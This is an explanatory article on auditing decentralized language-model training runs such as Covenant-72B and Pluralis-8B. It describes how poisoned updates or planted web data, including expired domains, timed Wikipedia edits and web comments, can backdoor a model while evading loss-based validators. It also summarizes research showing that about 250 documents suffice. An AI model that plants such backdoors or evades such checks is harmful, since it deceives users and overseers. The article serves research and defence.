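# Auditing decentralized AI models and detecting poisoned contributions

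## How many anonymous contributors train one model

In decentralized training, many separate parties train one AI model on their own computers, which exchange data over the ordinary internet. A large language model normally comes from a single company, which owns the machines, chooses the training text and knows who worked on each part. In a decentralized project, strangers lend the machines, and in some projects they also supply data, changes to the model, or text for it to learn from. Some work under pseudonyms and are paid in cryptocurrency. One resulting problem is auditing the model, which means establishing how it was made and whether it contains anything its users would object to. The other is detecting poisoned contributions, which means finding the few submissions designed to corrupt the model among many honest ones.

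*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two kinds of training that policy writing often conflates. In the paper's usage, distributed training spreads a run over several distant sites under one central party, which is how OpenAI trained GPT-4.5. Decentralized training pools computers from a community and has no central party, which no project had fully managed when the paper was written. The runs described below all have a coordinator, who sets the model design, data, software and rules but has given up, to varying degrees, control over who takes part. A *whitelisted* run admits only contributors the coordinator has approved, while a *permissionless* run is open to anyone with suitable hardware.

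### What a training step does

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, plus fixed instructions for combining them with an input. Text goes in as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the weights determine which token the model predicts next. In one *training step*, the computer runs a batch of text through the model and measures the error in its predictions, called the *loss*. It then computes the *gradient*, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. An optimizer, usually AdamW, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. From time to time the coordinator saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of all the weights, so that the run can resume from there after a failure.

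Machines in a data center exchange gradients after every step, but home connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that it would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek v3 (671 billion weights) this way at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. So the main problem in decentralized training is how to send less data, and the choice of what to send depends on how the contributors divide the work.

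### Full copies, split layers, generated answers

In *data parallelism*, every contributor holds a complete copy of the model and receives a different share of the text. Each trains alone for a while, then sends an update recording how its weights have changed. The average of these updates gives the next shared model, from which everyone continues. Douillard and colleagues showed in 2023 that contributors using their method, DiLoCo, could take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of copies, though. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 copies gives a factor of six.

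Each contributor to such a run needs hardware that can hold the whole model. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) expected each contributor to the 72-billion-weight model of the same name to supply at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. That is a data-center server, far more powerful than a gaming PC.

Gaming PCs can take part in training if the model is split into parts. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and in *pipeline parallelism* each contributor holds only a block of consecutive layers, called a *pipeline stage*. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of this type, Pluralis-8B, with seven stages. A lightweight program called a "trainer", which holds no weights, sends text to a machine in the first stage. That machine returns *activations*, the intermediate numbers that its layers compute, and the trainer forwards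 them to a machine in the next stage, and so on until the last stage computes the loss. Gradients then travel back along the same route, and each machine uses them to adjust its own layers. Several machines hold the same stage, and every 20 steps they average a different 5% of their weights to keep their copies similar.

The uncompressed activations for one 4,096-token passage come to 671 megabits at every boundary between stages, which would take several seconds to send over a home connection. The Agora design restricts the activations so that about 51 numbers per token are enough, instead of 5,120. Avraham and colleagues add that no single party ever has the full weights. This is true of an outside contributor with one machine, but it is harder to accept for Pluralis Research, the company behind the run, which kept its own machines in every stage and saved the checkpoints that newcomers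 downloaded.

Contributors can also divide the work of *reinforcement learning*, which usually comes after the main training. The model writes many answers to the same question, an automatic scorer grades them against each other, and an update makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. Writing the answers takes more machine time than computing the update, and contributors can do it with a copy of the model that is two to five steps old. INTELLECT-2, a run by the company Prime Intellect, used more than 800 nodes in this way to further train an existing model, QwQ-32B. According to Epoch AI, the machines writing answers used four times as much compute as the machines doing the training. Kryś and colleagues point to later benchmark results in which the resulting model seems to do worse than QwQ-32B, but they leave open whether decentralization contributed.

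### One round of SparseLoCo, with numbers

Covenant-72B divided its work by full copies and used SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo that Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, introduced. Write $\theta$ for the shared weights at the start of a round and $R$ for the number of contributors. Contributor $r$ takes $H$ ordinary training steps on its own share of the text ($H$ was 30 for Covenant-72B) and ends up with weights $\theta_r$. The difference is its *pseudo-gradient*:

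$$\Delta_r = \theta - \theta_r$$

The contributor then compresses it:

$$\hat{\Delta}_r = Q\big(\text{Top-}k(\beta e_r + \Delta_r)\big), \qquad e_r \leftarrow \beta e_r + \Delta_r - \hat{\Delta}_r$$

Here $e_r$ is a running store of everything the contributor has so far left unsent, and $\beta$ (0.95 in practice) makes old leftovers fade. Top-$k$ keeps the $k$ entries that are largest in size and sets the rest to zero. $Q$ rounds the survivors to one of four levels, so that each takes two bits. Finally everyone averages the compressed pseudo-gradients and takes one step, of size $\alpha$:

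$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \, \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \hat{\Delta}_r$$

Suppose a toy model has four weights and two contributors, A and B. Both stores start empty, only the two largest entries are kept, there is no rounding, and $\alpha = 1$.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights at the start | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| A's weights after local training | 0.60 | 2.10 | −1.00 | 0.30 |
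| B's weights after local training | 0.80 | 2.05 | −0.70 | 0.50 |
| A's pseudo-gradient | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B's pseudo-gradient | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0 |
| A sends | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B sends | 0.20 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| New shared weights | 0.70 | 2.00 | −0.85 | 0.40 |

Local training raised weight 2 on both machines, but the shared value stays the same because neither change was large enough to send. A stores its −0.10. If the next round produces the same change, A's entry for that weight becomes 0.95 × (−0.10) − 0.10 = −0.195, which is more likely to be sent.

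In Covenant-72B, each contributor kept 64 entries from every 4,096-entry block of its update. Each entry takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits (at 32 bits per weight) to 896, the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report. With this compression, contributors computed for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds.

DiLoCo sends the entire pseudo-gradient and adds momentum to the averaged update, so part of the movement from previous rounds carries over into the current one. SparseLoCo drops this shared momentum. Sarfi and colleagues argue that the store of unsent leftovers has much the same effect, and they have decent small-scale evidence for this. With eight workers training a model of 512 million weights, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.76 while sending 512 megabytes per exchange. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 with 17 megabytes,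 and ordinary training with an exchange at every step reached 2.69.

A hostile contributor could exploit the averaging step. If B had sent −30 for weight 3 instead of −0.30, the average would have been −15 and the shared weight would have jumped from −1 to 14. The Covenant-72B run rescaled submissions so that no abnormally large one could dominate, and a *validator*, the party that scores contributions, used a system named Gauntlet to choose which ones to include. A subtler problem is that a pseudo-gradient omits much of the detail of the training that produced it. At the run's settings, each one condenses 30 steps over roughly 11.8 million tokens into a single list of numbers.

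### Private data and supplied data

*Federated learning* uses nearly the same arithmetic for a different purpose, which is to train on data that participants do not want to hand over, such as private conversations or readings from cars. Each participant receives the model, trains it on its own records, and sends back only the update. Participants' data can differ greatly, and Sarfi and colleagues note that much of the federated literature concerns keeping training stable despite those differences.

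In volunteer runs like Covenant-72B, the coordinator supplies the text, divides it into similar shares and assigns them to contributors, who supply the hardware. This matters for detecting poison because anyone with access to the shares can read them, whereas federated projects are designed so that only the owner of the data can inspect it. A validator in a volunteer run can also test an update on the text its sender was assigned, although it remains uncertain whether the sender used that text.

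### The runs so far

| Run | How contributors divided the work | Who took part | Size of model | Training material | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Full copies | Whitelisted, up to 14 nodes | 10 billion weights | 1 trillion tokens | Lidin and colleagues |
| Consilience | Full copies | Whitelisted | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Lidin and colleagues |
| INTELLECT-2 | Generated answers | More than 800 nodes | 32 billion, already trained | Scored answers | Epoch AI |
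| Covenant-72B | Full copies | Permissionless, at most 20 used per round | 72 billion | About 1.1 trillion tokens | Lidin and colleagues |
| Pluralis-8B | Split layers | Open after automatic admission checks, 330 contributor nodes | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | Avraham and colleagues |

Covenant-72B is the most important case of anonymous contribution because it combined open participation with respectable model quality. It answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and the Consilience checkpoint scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing among four options. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was "a bit old fashioned in 2026", as he wrote in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449*. *checkpoint one*, from Templar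 (the project's name on its blockchain network, Bittensor), acknowledges that the token total is an estimate because the project's software could not count tokens exactly.

The number of people who trained Covenant-72B is also uncertain. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted work in each round, and the validator used the work of 16.9 of them. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 separate identities over the whole run. They treat this as a lower bound on participants because an identity can pass from one participant to another. But one party can also register several identities, which is the basis of a *Sybil attack*, so the true number could be lower.

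Activity since spring 2026 has included both finished runs and announcements. Pluralis-8B ran from 14 May to 23 June. Contributor machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, while only Pluralis ran the first and last stages and the admission service. Early in the run, Pluralis Research's public dashboard attributed 92% of the computing capacity to the company's own machines and 8% to contributors, though the outside share may well have grown later. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* gives a slightly higher token count for the run, 531.8 billion, and lists a successor from September 2026, Pluralis-13B, which was trained on 62.4 billion tokens, more to test new software than to produce a strong model.

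Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, left Bittensor in April. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post by a seller of blockchain infrastructure, reports that other participants restarted the project from its public code and promised a run with a trillion weights for the second half of May. The table omits this planned model because it includes only models that have been trained. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) disputes that Covenant-72B was the largest decentralized model. The company claims to have trained one with 107 billion weights in July 2025, and announced in March that it had begun retraining it in public. A press release is weak evidence for a company's own record, and 0G Labs's claim concerns size and slow connections, while Covenant-72B's also concerns open participation.

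Decentralized training runs are far smaller than frontier runs. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used between 6×10²² and 6×10²³ arithmetic operations, about 1,000 times less than the estimate for Grok 4, then among the largest models. The compute used in decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, and that used in frontier training about 5-fold. If both trends held, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI judged it unlikely that such projects would gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. The runs finished since then have not exceeded Epoch AI's range. Covenant-72B took about 4.8×10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six per weight per token, and Avraham and colleagues measured 3.1×10²² for the whole Pluralis-8B run.

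### Poisoning and backdoors

*Poisoning* means corrupting a model through what it trains on or the updates it receives. An attacker might plant text in the training data, send a doctored pseudo-gradient, return false activations from a pipeline stage, or submit answers that teach the model the wrong behavior. The term applies whatever the attacker's purpose, but that purpose matters a great deal for detection.

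Some attackers, perhaps rivals or people who object to the project, want to ruin the model or stop it from being finished. Pluralis Research's *Overview* of Agora predicts that a long run will eventually attract such people and lists a defense against them as "not yet implemented". Their sabotage is usually noticeable because the loss rises and benchmark scores fall. The coordinator can then go back to an earlier checkpoint and start excluding contributors. It is harder to tell malice from accident or laziness. In tests on a billion-weight model with no attacker, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered once fewer than about 85% of machines completed the averaging. Where contributors earn money, some will copy a neighbor's update to avoid doing the work.

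Other attackers want the model to succeed, but with a *backdoor*, hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen *trigger*, which can be a word, a phrase or a condition such as a particular topic. A programming assistant with a backdoor might write sound code for almost everyone but insert a security hole when it works on one company's software. Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the intended behavior appears. Each study defines its own test cases, so rates from different studies are rarely directly comparable.

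A validator that monitors the loss can easily miss a backdoor. Suppose the trigger occurs in one test passage out of a million, and the backdoor raises the loss on that passage by 10, a huge amount. The average test loss rises by only 0.00001, while the losses of SparseLoCo and DiLoCo compared above differed by a few hundredths. The attacker also has good reason to do the rest of the assigned work well, since a backdoor achieves little in a model that nobody uses. A scoring system that pays for lower loss could therefore rank such a contributor among its best.

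## What an outside auditor can and cannot check

A good test score does not rule out a backdoor, so anyone who doubts a shared model has to examine how its contributors trained it. Ideally, an outside auditor would start from the initial weights, redo every contributor's work in order, and compare the results with the updates each one sent. A doctored update would stand out, though not perfectly clearly, because even honest results can differ slightly when different chips round the same calculation differently. The comparison depends on five kinds of record, and decentralized runs tend to keep only part of each.

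| What the auditor needs | What a decentralized run usually records | Where the record fails |
|---|---|---|
| The data each contributor used | The text that the coordinator assigned | Contributors can train on other text too, and in federated learning the data never leaves its owner |
| The code and settings | The coordinator's public code and its history of changes | Contributors can run their own versions, and the coordinator can change settings mid-run |
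| The updates, in order | Files in online storage with upload times, and a list of those that counted | Whoever owns the storage can delete the files |
| Who sent them | An account number or pseudonym | One party can hold several accounts, and accounts can change hands |
| Who chose the rules | Software releases and the validator's published scores | The reasons stay private, and so does any training after the open run |

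When a contributor leaves, an auditor can lose part of the record needed to check its updates. In SparseLoCo, an update depends on the data, the shared weights, and the changes left unsent from earlier rounds, which are stored only on the contributor's machine. In the worked example above, contributor A's entry for weight 2 grew to −0.195 in the second round. An auditor who redid only that round would get −0.10 and might accuse A of cheating. To get the right answer, the auditor would have to redo all of A's work since A joined, using A's code.

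Checking the averaging is far easier. Anyone who has the shared weights before and after a round, the updates, and the rule for combining them can repeat the calculation without doing any training. If the result matches, nobody slipped an extra change into the model between rounds, though the updates themselves could still be poisoned.

### Covenant-72B: the training text

Covenant-72B is a good example of what an auditor can check in practice, because anyone could join the training run and its makers published a fair amount about it. The main phase used about 1.09 trillion tokens of web text from DCLM, a public collection. According to Lidin and colleagues, the project converted the text into tokens in advance and stored it in files called shards, so that contributors and the validator would work from the same copies. An auditor can search DCLM for suspicious passages. If the shards are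 still online, the auditor can also convert the collection again and check that the result matches them.

That still leaves open what each contributor trained on. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier model with 1.2 billion weights, from which the run's scoring system, Gauntlet, comes. Contributors to that model had to include the assigned text in their training data. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues regarded training on more than the assigned amount as a possible improvement and wanted a system that could reward it, so contributors could add their own text without breaking the rules. The validator compared each update's effect on assigned and unassigned text, but this gives only a statistical hint that the contributor used the assigned text and doesn't show what else it trained on.

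The record is less complete towards the end of the run. The last 14.2 billion tokens belonged to an *annealing* phase, a short final stretch in which the training steps shrink and the text is of higher quality. Lidin and colleagues report that the blend was 27% instructions, 20% synthetic web text, 15% code, 13% mathematics and 25% ordinary web text repeated from before, but they do not name the datasets behind those percentages. The public information card they posted with the model is even less complete, listing only one dataset, DCLM.

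This phase made up 1.3% of the training tokens, but it raised the model's MMLU score from 62.5% to 67.1%. Without it, Covenant-72B would have scored below LLaMA-2-70B instead of slightly above it. An auditor with limited time should probably start with this text, because there is little of it, it is poorly documented, and it visibly changed what the model could do.

### Code and settings that changed along the way

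The coordinator changed the training recipe several times. Around local step 80,000, with fewer contributors than planned, it stopped lowering the learning rate for 13,500 steps to extend the run. After about 110,000 local steps, the loss began to level off, and the coordinator cut $\alpha$, the size of the shared step after averaging, from 1 to 0.65. An auditor who repeated the averaging with $\alpha = 1$ throughout would get a mismatch from that point on and might suspect tampering. Templar also reports revising the reward mechanism during the run. When contributors found ways to work faster, the project gave them less time.

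An auditor can check some of the run's rules in the project's public code history. On 5 January 2026, joellidin (2026) published *v2.1.19*, the software change that prepared the annealing phase. The history shows which files it altered and that the new phase was to begin at round 6,100. The same account proposed the change and accepted it into the main code that day, which gives some idea of who controlled the rules of this open run. The settings allowed 550 rounds for the steps to shrink to zero, but the technical report places the end of the phase at round 6,190, only 90 rounds after it began. A later change may well explain the difference, but an auditor would have to find it.

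Contributors may also have run something other than the coordinator's public code. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, they received a baseline script and were free to adapt it. Learn Bittensor, a guide to the blockchain network behind both runs, warns that anyone who uses only the default code will lose their place. The guide recommends H100 chips, which are older than the B200s that Covenant-72B required, so it may describe an earlier stage of the project. But contributors to Covenant-72B had the same incentive to write their own code, because they competed for rewards and better private code earned more. If the warning held for Covenant-72B too, most of the updates in the model came from programs that no outsider has seen.

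Some of the written record can be tested with arithmetic alone. Lidin and colleagues report 72,747,327,488 weights, a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens, and a single table of numbers that serves both to read tokens in and to predict them. The model card has a vocabulary of 262,144. In a standard model of this design, each of the 80 layers has 855,654,400 weights, a last small component has 8,192, and each table has 8,192 per token in the vocabulary. With the card's vocabulary and two separate tables, the sum is

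$$80 \times 855{,}654{,}400 + 8{,}192 + 2 \times 262{,}144 \times 8{,}192 = 72{,}747{,}327{,}488$$

which matches the reported total exactly. The technical report's own description would give 70,600,368,128. The slip is harmless, and opening the weights file would settle it, but it is a reason to trust the files over the prose wherever both exist.

The published figures match the reported token count less closely. At the published settings, a contributor processes 11.8 million tokens in a round. With an average of 16.9 contributors per round, the 6,100 rounds of the main phase come to 1.22 trillion tokens, about 12% more than the 1.09 trillion in the technical report. Templar applied a correction for failed uploads, which may account for the gap. Its progress report does not give the formula, so an outsider cannot confirm this.

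### Did anyone keep the updates?

During the run, anyone could read the updates. Each contributor uploaded its pseudo-gradients to its own online storage account and posted the account's location and a read-only key on the blockchain. Templar presents this as a transparent, time-stamped record of contributions, which is a reasonable description for an observer who downloaded everything at the time.

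An auditor who arrives later depends on whether the files still exist. The blockchain held the contributors' scores and the addresses of the storage accounts, but the updates were in those accounts, which the contributors controlled and could empty or close. The release that Lidin and colleagues describe includes intermediate and final checkpoints from the main training and checkpoints from the later fine-tuning, but not the updates or the validator's logs. The January software change also extended a cleanup script so that it could delete stored gradients, checkpoints and lists of selected contributors. Such scripts are routine, and nothing in the change indicates that anyone ran this one on the Covenant-72B records. But there is also no evidence of an archive, and an auditor should assume there is none until somebody produces it.

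Storage costs would have been a motive to delete updates. At the reported compression, each update takes up about 2 gigabytes, so the roughly 105,000 used in the run would fill about 208 terabytes. The rejected submissions would add about 90 more. That is a lot for a volunteer to store indefinitely, though it would have been a small expense compared with the training.

The validator's logs also matter because, in the 1.2-billion-weight run, the validator with the largest *stake* (tokens put at risk to guarantee good behavior) supplied both the checkpoints and the list of contributors whose work counted. Lidin and colleagues chose this for simplicity and expected to decentralize it later. Templar describes a similar arrangement for Covenant-72B's checkpoints. A score on the blockchain shows that the validator rated a contributor highly, but to find out why, an auditor would need the test passages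 and the losses the validator measured on them. It is also unclear who holds any surviving logs, since Covenant AI has left the network and BlockEden.xyz refers to Templar as a former name of the subnet.

The published checkpoints are useful even without the updates. Covenant AI's *Covenant72B*, an earlier model card, points to a checkpoint saved after 420 billion tokens. If someone discovered a trigger in the final model, they could try it on each earlier checkpoint and work out roughly when the backdoor appeared. Identifying who inserted it would be harder, because a gap of 100 billion tokens between checkpoints covers about 560 rounds and more than 9,000 updates.

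### The contributors and the offline training

Very little is public about the people behind those updates. The 1.2-billion-weight run required no approval or identification, and the identities counted in Covenant-72B are only account numbers. A server with eight B200 chips is expensive, so many contributors probably rented theirs, in which case a cloud company knows who paid. In a related point about governments, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says that cloud firms collect enough data on their customers to know who rents large amounts of computing power. But that argument concerns frontier-scale training. A single eight-chip server would attract no attention, and an outside auditor has no right to see customer records.

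After the open run, Lidin and colleagues produced Covenant-72B-Chat, the version that most users would talk to, through *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. They did this "offline", on about 14.8 billion tokens, so there were no outside contributors, public scores or shared shards to examine. They document the settings in detail, including a peak learning rate of 3.57×10⁻⁶ in the second stage. For the data, they cite open conversation collections and list subjects such as chat, code and mathematics. A copy of the model card, Covenant AI's *Covenant-72B-Chat*, lists no dataset and refers readers to the technical report.

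It is unclear who did all the later training. TAO Daily's *Templar and Gradients Deliver Covenant72B Production-Ready DeAI Model* credits Gradients, a second Bittensor network, with part of it. TAO Daily is a promotional trade site, and the technical report's account of the fine-tuning does not mention Gradients. The two accounts may describe different versions of the model. An auditor would want to know which version is in circulation before testing it.

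### Why the weights do not settle it

Anyone can download Covenant-72B's weights, but they don't replace the missing records. The model's behavior comes from billions of weights acting together on a particular input, so in general an auditor has to run an input to find out what the model does with it. With a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible inputs of ten tokens. An auditor who does not know the trigger has almost no chance of guessing a long and unusual one. Researchers have methods for searching the weights themselves for signs of a backdoor, but those methods also have limits.

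The weights also carry no record of who changed them. In the worked example, weight 3 ended at −0.85 because B sent −0.30 and A sent nothing, but two contributors sending −0.15 each would have produced the same value. Each update changes only one in every 64 weights, but over 6,190 rounds the average weight received about 1,600 contributions. A publisher can digitally sign the final file so that users can tell whether someone has altered their copy, but the signature covers only changes made after publication.

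### Secure aggregation

The updates in the runs described so far were readable for a time, but many federated projects deliberately make them unreadable. Their participants train on private records, and an update can reveal a lot about the data behind it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz et al., 2017) gave the standard solution, which lets a server learn the sum of everyone's updates without learning any individual update.

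Suppose participants A, B and C want to add their values, which are 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 20 for A and B, 35 for A and C, and 50 for B and C. In each pair, one participant adds the number to its value and the other subtracts it.

| | Real update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 20 + 35 | 59 |
| B | 7 | − 20 + 50 | 37 |
| C | 1 | − 35 − 50 | −84 |
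| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The masks cancel only when all the masked values are added together. In the real protocol, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so each masked value on its own looks completely random. Participants also give each other fragments of their secrets in advance, so that if someone's phone loses its connection, the others can remove the leftover masks.

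If C were an attacker and submitted 100 instead of 1, the server would receive a total of 111. Its operator might notice that something was wrong but could not tell who was responsible. A subtler change would not be noticeable in the total, and an archive of every message the server received would contain only random-looking numbers. The protocol is meant to hide individual submissions, so the auditor loses the evidence that an open run makes public.

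Cryptography can restore a little of the inspection that secure aggregation prevents. *ACORN* (Bell et al., 2023) lets each participant prove that its update stays within an agreed size without revealing the update. This stops a crude submission like C's 100, but a backdoor within the size limit would still get through because the proof doesn't cover what the update teaches the model. Covenant-72B had no privacy reason to use secure aggregation, since the coordinator supplied public text. A hospital network training on patient records does have a privacy reason, and it has to decide how much inspection to give up.

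### Are closed laboratories any easier to audit?

Defenders of open runs can fairly reply that these gaps are visible only because the project published so much. An outsider can criticize Covenant-72B's learning-rate schedule, compare its model card with its technical report, and read the source code of its cleanup script, but no comparable material is public for most commercial models.

The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which a Stanford-led team published in December 2025, supports this view of the industry. The team scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they build their main model, what it can do, and how people use it. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though stricter indicators may explain part of the fall. Companies disclosed particularly little about their training data and computing power, and Covenant-72B's makers published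 more on both than many large companies do.

The index did not score Covenant-72B, however, and its results do not show that decentralization itself makes developers more open. The top score, 95, went to IBM, a conventional company that trains its own models. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all scored below average, although anyone can download their models' weights. Covenant-72B's makers measured their progress against K2, a 65-billion-weight model trained in an ordinary data center, whose developers had published checkpoints from throughout its training. So a single developer can be as open as any volunteer project.

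On balance, open runs seem easier for the public to examine but harder for an auditor to investigate thoroughly after something has gone wrong. A laboratory that publishes nothing may still have complete logs, know which employee changed which setting, and be able to rerun a suspicious stretch of training. It could show all of this to an outside auditor, or a court could order it to. In a permissionless run, some of the evidence never reaches the coordinator. For example, a court order to Covenant AI would not produce the private code of an anonymous contributor who left in November.

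### Disclosure duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act makes some of this disclosure mandatory. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. In the European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary, providers name large public datasets, describe private ones in general terms, list the most heavily used websites, and give information about user data and synthetic data. The template covers every stage from the main training to the final fine-tuning.

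For Covenant-72B, a summary of this kind would be most useful for the annealing and fine-tuning data, which the makers have described least. It would be of limited help against poisoning, because the template describes data by dataset and website, while a poisoned document is one page among billions. A provider also cannot summarize text that a contributor added privately.

The Act exempts providers of open models from keeping detailed technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, provided the model has a free and open-source license and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The training summary and a copyright policy are still required. The exemption is a drawback for auditors, because the documentation would have described how the model was trained and where its data came from. It does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which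 the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that. Pluralis-8B may not be subject to any of these duties, because its training used about a third of 10²³ operations, the rough threshold the Commission's guidelines suggest for counting a model as general-purpose.

All of these duties fall on the *provider*, which the Act defines as the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. This definition fits an ordinary company easily, but how well it fits a decentralized run depends on how much central control is left. Kryś and colleagues distinguish algorithmic centralization, where one server combines the updates, from operational centralization, where an organization assigns the work and monitors the machines. Covenant-72B had little algorithmic centralization,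 because every contributor downloaded the selected updates and averaged them itself. Its operational centralization was high. Covenant AI chose the text, changed the settings, fine-tuned the result and released it under its own brand, so it looks like the provider on any natural reading. The Commission's guidelines support this reading, since they usually treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider of a model the consortium develops, although the whole consortium may be the provider in some cases.

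If Gradients did some of the fine-tuning, that would probably not change the answer. Under the same guidelines, a party that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and the fine-tuning that Lidin and colleagues describe used about 1.3%.

Responsibility would be much harder to assign for a training run with no company behind it. Full decentralization is a stated goal in the field, and Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network could have no obvious point of accountability. Contributors supply updates but do not market anything under their own names. Validators hold tokens and may be as anonymous as the contributors. The most likely responsible party would be whoever uploads the finished weights under their own name, and that person may know no more about the training data than the public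 does.

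## Poisoned training data

An attacker can influence a shared model without ever joining the run. Nearly all of Covenant-72B's text came from DCLM, which consists of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Anyone who had published a suitable page before the crawl might have had a document in the shards that the coordinator handed out. The contributor who received it would have trained on it in good faith and sent an honest update, so checking contributors for misconduct would not have helped. (An attacker with less patience could alter a finished model and upload the copy, but that leaves the original untouched.)

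Data that only one contributor holds, such as a hospital's records or extra text that a volunteer adds, can also be poisoned. The poison affects the model in the same way, but the coordinator cannot filter it out first.

### From a web page to the training set

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so. One targets large image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, from which each user downloads the images afresh. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such datasets, for $60. To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers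 bought some expired domains and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

An attacker could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Its editors revert most vandalism quickly, but training datasets use periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot software visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore time an edit to land just before an article is copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure. They also searched two image datasets for signs that anyone had bought domains to poison the data, and found none.

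Ordinary web pages are harder to target because the attacker doesn't know which ones a crawler will collect or which will survive filtering. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds that comments left on other people's sites would end up in training data. They posted nothing to live sites. Instead, they replaced real comments in archived pages with their own text, then ran the pages through the software used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

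| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All of the above | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, so an attacker who picked only pages with comments would need about 6,300. Graf and colleagues caution that some sites may block automated posting, which would raise the number, and other datasets have different filters. DCLM's makers used the same tool to extract text, so the figures are a rough guide to Covenant-72B's data.

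The same analysis ruled out poisoning through automated advertisements, whose text never reached the dataset because Common Crawl saves a page before the advertisements load.

### The 250-document study

A poisoned document in a training batch affects the weights as any other text does. If the document pairs a trigger with some behavior, the weights move slightly towards producing that behavior after the trigger. Ordinary text almost never contains a rare trigger, so the rest of the training data does little to directly weaken that association.

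Researchers used to state the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the percentage was the right measure in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained 72 models in total, running every setup three times and training extra versions of the two smaller models on half and double the data.

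The backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured its effect by *perplexity*, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so their share of the largest dataset, 260 billion tokens, was

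$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The poisoned share of the 600-million-weight model's standard dataset was 0.0035%, more than 20 times higher, with much the same result. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so an attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest dataset would have to place about 155,000 documents of this length. If 250 are enough, extra clean data gives no protection, and a larger crawl gives the attacker more places to publish.

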